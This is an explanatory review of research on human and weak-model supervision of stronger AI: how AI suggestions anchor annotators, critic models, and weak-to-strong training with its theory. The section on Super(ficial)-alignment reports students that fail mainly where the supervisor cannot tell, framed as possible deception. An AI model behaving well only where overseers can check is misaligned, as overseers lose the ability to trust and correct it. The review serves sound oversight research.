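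The remaining mistakes are also more concentrated. The student wrongly accepted 90 of the 100 false claims that quote an exact percentage, while the supervisor alone accepted 60. After the review, 75 of those labels are wrong, because the supervisor caught only half of the 30 mistakes that the student added. Assistance reduced the overall error rate from 20% to 14% but made the worst systematic error more frequent. Training on these labels would reinforce that error, since every wrong label is one the student already gives.

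High agreement between annotators, which developers often take as a sign of reliable labels, becomes misleading for the same reason. In the New York data, all five annotators agreed in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when the software highlighted GPT-4's labels for all of them in advance. A fair test of a model therefore needs labels from people who have not seen its answers.

### Which wrong suggestions get through

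Annotators don't accept every AI suggestion. For *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 students to mark whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or had nothing to do with them. On tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model.

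That comparison makes the suggestions look better than they were, because the researchers took the test tweets from the same 200 that had trained the model. Its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the students who checked. The rest of the task gives better evidence that the students did check. The model was right on only 68% of the expert-labelled tweets held back from training, and the students rejected 27–28% of its suggestions, with no sign that they trusted it more in the second round. Many of the rejected suggestions were plainly wrong. The model tended to treat any tweet containing the word "measures" as a comment on government policy, including one about the protective suit that Naomi Campbell wore on a trip.

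The researchers also trained classifiers on the students' labels. Those trained on assisted labels predicted the experts' labels better than those trained on unassisted labels, and at least as well as those trained on the experts' own labels. The suggestions were useful here because they passed the experts' judgements on to untrained students, but they would presumably have passed on the experts' mistakes as well.

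Those students could correct the model because its mistakes were easy to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted different kinds of error to measure how much this matters. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Annotators caught 82% of the errors in which the figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count. In one table, the figure was right, but understanding why required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of annotators accepted it. The study used only ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few examples, but the gap between the kinds of error is large.

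Review removes many slips that anyone can spot but leaves systematic errors that come from a misunderstood rule, so it changes the kind of mistakes in a dataset as well as their number.

Seeing three wrong AI suggestions at the start did not make annotators more careful later, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth did not raise accuracy. When annotators were asked to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer. They missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Annotators' attitudes to AI mattered more than these features of the task. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

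### Can people check answers they don't know?

In these labelling tasks, the annotator could in principle find the answer on the screen. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the harder situation in which the model knows more than its supervisor. They gave each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an artificial language.

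For every question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six questions with each of GPT-4's answers, written by GPT-4 to guide their research into whether the answer was right.

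The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did better than someone would have by accepting every answer without research. Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39 did not show this difference, so the effect may not be real.

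More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's 12 wrong answers after researching them than before. Their confidence in its right answers rose more, so the research had some value. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One had checked whether the suggested research questions fitted the AI's answer and, because they all did, concluded that the answer was right.

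When people weigh evidence well, searching for problems should lower their confidence in wrong answers on average, because some searches will turn up a contradiction. They can still become surer of a particular wrong answer if they find no problems with it. Participants' average confidence rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence that fit the answer, a tendency known as confirmation bias. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and these may have happened to be on questions where easily found material is misleading.

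GPT-4's guidance was also weak. Specialists who looked at the wrong answers thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions while chatting freely with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half also saw arguments the model had written for both answers. The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments.

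| Experiment | Model alone | People with the model | People with the model and extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (GPT-3.5) | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Main (GPT-4) | 75% | 74% | 73% |

In the preliminary experiment, people who only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who saw arguments for both sides did only about as well as the model, even though the method is meant to catch the model's mistakes.

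These results seem to contradict a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts from the part of the study that used exam questions and found little sign of this. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model.

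They propose a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of any set. Accepting its answers to the other 60 gives 40 + 42 = 82 right answers, more than either would get alone, even though the person never caught a mistake on an unfamiliar question. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts can't prove this explanation, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. But it fits the other part of the study, where participants had little knowledge to use because they answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, and the length of the conversation was unrelated to success.

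Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help, questions with two answers, and people without expertise. Experts might do better, and so might people judging a longer debate between models. Also, no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from seeing it.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critique gives the annotator something more specific to check than a verdict does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding task in which a program had to prevent access to files outside one folder. The program checked whether a file's path began with the folder's name. The AI critic flagged that files in another folder would pass this check if that folder's name began the same way. A programmer who had missed this could confirm it in a minute.

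Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was written to be hard to detect. People found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they saw eight critiques from a model. Overall, assisted people reported about 50% more flaws. They also rated summaries written by the model lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6, so the critiques would have changed the training signal.

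The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But people with assistance made more critiques overall, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. People edited only 15% of the critiques they took from the model.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT. To create training examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Contractors who edited or deleted CriticGPT's comments produced reviews about as thorough as the model's,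 with fewer invented problems than the model alone but more than contractors working alone. In another OpenAI comparison, reviewers preferred the critiques of assisted contractors to those of unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

The researchers then applied a version of the critic to ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The gap between these rates doesn't measure how much critiques improved reviewers' judgment, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a complaint that they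 would not have made themselves.

The study did not test whether a model trained with such reviews would write better code, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but they warned that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce its own, and that consistent biases in the labels may do more damage during training than the mistakes they replace. If a critic always complains about one harmless stylistic habit, and reviewers usually agree, a reward model will learn to penalise that habit.

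### What annotators should see, and when

The form of AI assistance can matter more than whether annotators get any. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine ways of helping people check whether sentences written by Gemini were true. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest.

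Annotators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, up from 71% without help. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people working alone, despite several warnings that the output could be misleading. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Annotators who saw only the search results and quotations did better than those without help on the sentences the AI had judged correctly (79%) and no worse on the others (64%, compared with 62% without help). This was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy.

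Developers can also give people assistance only on sentences where the AI is not confident. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI's verdict was used where it was confident and a majority vote of unassisted people decided the other 280 sentences. Showing those people the quotations raised it to 91.3%. In a later round, however, the annotators had become more skilled, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

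Another remedy is to ask for the annotator's judgement before showing the AI's. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype that does this for eye doctors by first showing them the original images without an AI assessment. But the AI can still sway the annotator's final judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final figure. They gave their own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44, whether or not the AI's was better, and the AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. An expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 70% would end up at around 53%.

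The first judgement is therefore most useful if the software saves it. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators label each sentence before anyone considers the model's answer. A senior expert then reviews selected disagreements, and the annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it. The paper does not compare this with showing suggestions first, but the invented case illustrates the difference. The supervisor and student disagree on 120 of the 1,000 claims. If an expert settled all of these correctly, 120 mistakes would remain, compared with 140 when the supervisor reviewed the student's suggestions. Of the false claims that quote an exact percentage, 60 would have wrong labels instead of 75. However, someone must judge every claim from scratch, and the expert never sees the 120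 mistakes that the supervisor and student share.

Using another model as the reviewer doesn't avoid anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave model judges earlier scores or labels along with the text to be judged. In a test on industry data with human labels, seeing the earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made, and changed about 10% of their correct judgements to the wrong label they had seen. Hiding the earlier label is simpler than asking the judge to reason step by step or to ignore the label. Neither of those reduced the overall effect, although the instruction to ignore the label improved accuracy in the industry test.

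Where annotators do review suggestions, developers can measure how many mistakes get through by mixing in suggestions they know to be wrong. The result depends on which mistakes they plant. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, annotators caught four in five wrong digits but fewer than one in three errors that required understanding the rules, so a test using only wrong digits would have overstated how well they catch mistakes.

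## Does a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels copy the mistakes?

Some mistakes that reviewers miss end up in the training data, and the trained model may or may not repeat them. This is hardest to test on questions that human supervisors get wrong, where it matters most, because the experimenter needs the correct answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by using a small language model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. The small model makes many mistakes on tasks with known answers, so the researchers could check which mistakes the student repeated. The small model's mistakes may differ in kind from human ones, which limits what researchers can conclude about human supervisors from the experiment.

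### The 2023 experiment

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For each of 22 language tasks, the researchers followed the same steps:

1. They split the training examples in half and fine-tuned a small model on the correct answers to the first half. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half, giving a probability for each answer.
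3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The researchers then tested all three models on new questions. The student and the ceiling model started out identical, so the difference between their scores shows how much accuracy the student lost by training on the supervisor's labels.

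The language tasks included judging whether an answer to a science question is right and whether someone's excuse is valid. The researchers turned them all into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best next move. For the puzzles, the supervisor trained on 50,000 examples and labelled another 50,000 with its predicted best move.

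For the last task, the models learned to predict which of two chatbot replies an annotator had preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT's reward models. The annotators' choices served as the "ground truth", but they contain mistakes. The ceiling is therefore a reward model trained directly on those choices, and it may not always identify the better reply.

### How much of the gap students recovered

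Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of models, but by widely varying amounts. On the language tasks, students with far more pretraining compute than their supervisors still recovered more than 20% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. This share, the PGR, rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

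On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% for some students only somewhat larger than their supervisors, but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before any training on puzzles. The base models had seen games between good players in pretraining, and the weak labels apparently made these students worse at using what they had learned.

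On reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than their supervisors unless developers improve the method. They did not train a policy against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to the remaining mistakes during reinforcement learning. They also left open why students did so much worse on reward modelling than on the language tasks.

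One objection is that the language tasks were easy for the students because their pretraining text already contained similar questions with good answers. An experiment with images partly addresses this. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of test images. The students were two newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each student, using AlexNet's labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, which is 58% and 42% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to their ceilings. So a student can outperform its supervisor on a task whose answers were not in its pretraining data, provided pretraining has taught it to tell the relevant things apart.

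### Signs that students copied

The high agreement between students and supervisors, a sign of shared mistakes, appeared on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

The change in the student's accuracy during training also suggests copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modelling task rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. The student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's labels, including the incorrect ones. Memorising repeated examples often makes models worse, but it can't explain this fall because each example was new. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

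Stopping each student's training when it was most accurate would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, this was also 10 points better than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Developers can't use this method, because finding the most accurate point requires the correct answers.

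Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is surprising because a larger model should be better able to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors, at least with limited fine-tuning data. If so, the result depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes, and a student might copy many more of them if they were easier to imitate.

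A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still carry the right answers in its internal activations. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. A probe on the original base model was right 72% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the supervisor's faulty labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the faulty labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though its own answers still reflected some of the supervisor's mistakes.

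Inheritance means repeating the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs, not just on the training examples. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes cases in which a student fits its supervisor's mistakes on the training data and still does better than the supervisor on test questions.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

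L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w is the supervisor's. The term f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, depending on whether f is above a threshold t. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a given target is smallest when f equals that target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single mixed target:

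(1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂

Suppose a claim is true, but the supervisor gives it a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 70%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards the supervisor's mistaken 20%. With α = 0.75 and a threshold of 50%, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student becomes more confident in the right answer.

The same method can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. If the supervisor gives another true claim a probability of 90% and the student gives it 30%, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. This is below the student's 0.3, so training moves the student further from the truth. The extra term helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when the two disagree.

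The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student learn what the task is from the supervisor before its own answers count for much. The method also resets the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers round to yes. Otherwise, the student could satisfy the second term by confidently giving the same answer to everything.

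With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of their mistakes. The benefit of stopping training at the best moment shrank from 15 points to about 5. In a few cases, students' answers were correct more often than they matched the supervisor's.

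The method made results slightly worse when the student was small or close to the supervisor in size, as one would expect if the student's answers were no better than the labels. It also failed on some tasks where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. Because the threshold depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be yes, the method suits questions with a few possible answers and can't be applied directly to free text.

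Several standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely did not help, and neither did a loss function designed for noisy labels. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the question, which makes them harder to handle than errors spread evenly over the data.

### Training through intermediate models

The researchers tried bootstrapping on chess, where students recovered much more from supervisors close to them in size. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. Using two intermediate models improved PGR, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a larger gap between the models had not lowered PGR.

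Reward modelling did improve after a round of ordinary next-token training on the conversations and replies, without any information about which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model had the same preparation. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

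Later work on preferences also found that the size of the gap between supervisor and student matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a newer form of bootstrapping, in which each student learns only from labels that a separate predictor rates as reliable, then becomes the next supervisor. The largest model did better when trained this way than when trained directly on the weakest model's labels. Because the method also filters labels, this result doesn't show that intermediate models are enough by themselves.

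### Later tests on open models

OpenAI has not released the models that Burns and colleagues used, so later researchers have mostly repeated the experiment with models whose parameters anyone can download. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled data from 15 of the original language tasks for three students with 7 to 9 billion, which were trained with the confidence loss. The paper tries to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75%. It proposes that the two models have learned different things, so the student can combine what it learns from the labels with what it already knew. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite the paper as evidence that the gain depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement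 each other.

Answering yes/no questions is very different from how people use language models. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had small chat models write full solutions to mathematics problems, then trained much larger base models on those solutions, including the mistakes. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. The supervisor and ceiling accuracies below are calculated from the paper's PGR figures.

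| Models and test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B to 70B), GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8B to 70B), MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek (7B to 67B), GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (7B to 67B), MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% |

PGR is unreliable when the gap is small, as in the first row. The student there scored 0.4 points higher than its supervisor on 1,319 questions, or about five more right answers, which could easily be chance. The DeepSeek student's 14-point gain on the same test is much more convincing.

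When Shi and colleagues removed solutions on which the supervisor was inconsistent and had the improved student answer the discarded questions, PGR rose to between 90% and 127%. In three of the four cases, the student outperformed the "ceiling" model, which had trained on the datasets' own solutions. This may be because models learn more easily from solutions written by other models.

The form of the supervision matters too. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that strong students benefited from weaker teachers that reasoned in a structured way, whatever the teachers' size and even if their final answers were often wrong. Perhaps the student learns to work through a problem step by step, which it can do better than the teacher, so the teacher's errors at particular steps matter less. That would not protect a student whose teacher makes the same reasoning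 mistake every time. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on automated labels to check individual steps of biological reasoning may learn the labellers' systematic errors.

A weak specialist may also affect skills it was not meant to teach. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong student learned to match a smaller expert's outputs on mathematics. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, passing the expert's 51.8%. Its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell from 26.3% to 25.9%, about the same as the expert's 26.0%. The paper suggests that the student absorbed the expert's limitations, but a drop of 0.4 points is too small to show that. With a modified method, the student scored 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0% on IFBench.

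In a recent paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot replies people preferred, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%.

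That figure should be read with caution because the correct labels guided the agents' search. The agents never saw those labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those labels. Applying the methods to other tasks is a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse.

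Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code. They had a similar problem when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the base model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would have helped. Like the confidence loss, these methods depend on the student's own judgments already being fairly accurate.

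### Students that fail where the supervisor can't tell

High average accuracy can hide a problem if the student's remaining mistakes are mostly on questions the supervisor doesn't understand. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this by giving students a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's. Small supervisors, mainly versions of GPT-2, learned from 4,000 correct comparisons to prefer harmless replies and then labelled 4,000 more for a larger student. In one version, the loss also rewarded the student for preferring a harmful reply. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on comparisons that favoured helpful replies.

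The researchers looked at the test cases that a student got right when harmlessness was the only goal and wrong when a second goal was added. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right choice at least a 75% probability. When the students were reward models, between about 20% and more than 50% of these cases were ones that the student's base model knew by this measure and the supervisor did not. The share was larger when the gap between student and supervisor was larger. A supervisor that checked only the answers it understood would have missed these failures.

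Yang and colleagues call this deception, but nothing in the experiment requires the student to intend to deceive. When the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so they give the student little reason to choose the right answer when another goal conflicts with it. Larger students also know more things that the supervisor doesn't, so more of their losses would fall on such cases by chance. The researchers tested for this and found that the share of losses grew faster than the share of such cases, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase. They did not rule out the effect of poor labels. For students with no conflicting goal, they acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

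Training only on correct, confident labels did not solve the problem. This fits the simpler explanation, because those labels leave out the cases the supervisor's knowledge doesn't cover, so the remaining data doesn't train the model against the second goal in those cases. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the share of losses in these cases but did not eliminate it, perhaps because the intermediate model's knowledge covered some of them.

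## Why are some mistakes copied and others filtered out?

Small supervisors are less accurate than larger ones and also make different mistakes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference affects the student. Burns and colleagues separated the two by building artificial supervisors that were equally accurate but wrong about different questions. Some students were barely more accurate than the labels they learned from, while others were much more accurate.

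### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The simplest tests used linear probes, which classify questions from a model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on science questions and trained each supervisor on only the first k numbers in each recording. The student received all the numbers, so it could match any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labelled 13,000 more for the student.

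These students hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the mistakes too. They did not copy them perfectly, probably because they trained on a limited number of examples with a light penalty on large weights.

In a second test, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct answers until the labels were exactly as accurate as those in the first test. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, to combine both kinds of mistake. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the supervisor's own.

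Random label flips leave most labels right in every group of questions the student can recognise, so the student that fits the labels best doesn't reproduce the flips. Some flips will line up with a feature by chance in a small dataset, but these coincidences weaken as the dataset grows. When the supervisor uses a subset of the student's features, one setting of the student's weights reproduces every mistake. That setting fits the labels better than the correct answers do, and more data makes it easier to find.

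Burns and colleagues also tried several kinds of mistake on their language tasks. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate, choosing which ones to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on correct answers was least confident
- where that strong model was right and most confident

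The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets of labels, although all had the same accuracy. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on a real weak model's labels tended to improve at first and then start learning its mistakes. When the mistakes were on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner.

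Prompt length is easy to detect, and real annotators' mistakes can also correlate with it. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to invent mistakes that a student model will filter out, but randomly flipped labels are a poor stand-in for human errors.

### Splitting an error in two

Most theoretical work considers a simpler problem, in which the models predict a number and training minimises the average squared error. For some students, there is then an exact formula for how much of the supervisor's error they copy. The version below comes from Li and Cai.

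Let f be the true answer to each question and g = f + e the supervisor's answer, so e is the supervisor's error. The student can represent any weighted sum of a fixed set of features. With unlimited data, training finds the weighted sum closest to the supervisor's answers. This is a projection, P, which splits the error into Pe, the part that the student can represent, and Qe, the remainder, which is uncorrelated with all of the student's features.

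The truth splits in the same way, into Pf and Qf. A student trained on g learns Pf + Pe, so it differs from the truth by Pe − Qf. These two terms are uncorrelated, so their squares add up. Writing ‖·‖² for the average squared value over all questions:

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖², where A = ‖Qf‖²

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

gain over the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − A

A is the error that would remain even if the student trained on correct labels.

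Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area alone, so it can't reproduce variation in price that floor area doesn't explain. If the supervisor adds €100 too much per square metre, the student copies the whole mistake. Now suppose the supervisor instead adds €10,000 for a red front door and subtracts €10,000 for any other colour, and half the houses of every size have red doors. The student copies none of this mistake, because it has no information about door colour and the errors average to zero at every size.

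Li and Cai give an example with two cases. The supervisors' average error is 5 in both, but the student does better than the supervisors in one and worse in the other.

| | Mostly filtered | Mostly copied |
|---|---|---|
| Error the student can represent, ‖Pe‖² | 1 | 4 |
| Error the student can't represent, ‖Qe‖² | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Error after training on correct labels, A | 2 | 2 |
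| Student's error | 3 | 6 |
| Gain over the supervisors | 2 | −1 |

Each column averages two supervisors. In the left column, the first supervisor has an error of 8, none of which the student can represent, and the second has an error of 2, all of which the student can represent. A student trained only on the first would have an error of 2, and a student trained only on the second would have an error of 4, for an average of 3. So the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. The arithmetic is the same for a single supervisor with both kinds of error.

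If developers knew only that a supervisor's error was 5 and that A was 2, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7. The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best choice. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when errors had more structure. Li and Cai do not establish how often the most accurate supervisor is the wrong choice among real supervisors.

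### Why unlabelled data cannot show which case holds

Developers can ask both models as many unlabelled questions as they like. This tells them exactly where the student departs from the supervisor, but not whether those departures are corrections. If s is the student's answer and q = g − s is the part of the supervisor's answer that the student dropped, then

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, q⟩

where ⟨f, q⟩ is the average product of the true answer and the dropped part. Everything else in the formula is observable, but this term requires the truth.

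Li and Cai illustrate the problem with three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student has u and z as features but not v. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and drops v. If the true answer is ½u + v, the supervisor weighted v correctly, and dropping it raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the true answer is −½u − v, the supervisor gave v the wrong sign, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

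The unlabelled questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in the two situations. Any method that uses only these will therefore, in one of the situations, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved. Training more students or collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't help, but a limited number of correct labels can supply the missing term.

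Outside knowledge can also help developers calculate the gain. If they know that the student could represent the truth perfectly, the dropped part must be uncorrelated with the truth, so ⟨f, q⟩ is zero and the gain depends only on observable terms.

### When disagreement measures improvement

This is the assumption behind a result by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's, and prove that

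student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is smaller than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree, when all three are measured as squared distances. The proof assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two is also available. Training picks the point in this set closest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The proof does not depend on how the supervisor was trained or what mistakes it makes.

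If A were 0 rather than 2 in the "mostly filtered" case above, the misfit would be 4 and the student's error 1. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. They conclude that developers may want supervisors whose answers the student has trouble fitting. This conclusion applies only to disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can. A student that ignored its labels would also disagree with them, but wouldn't necessarily be any better.

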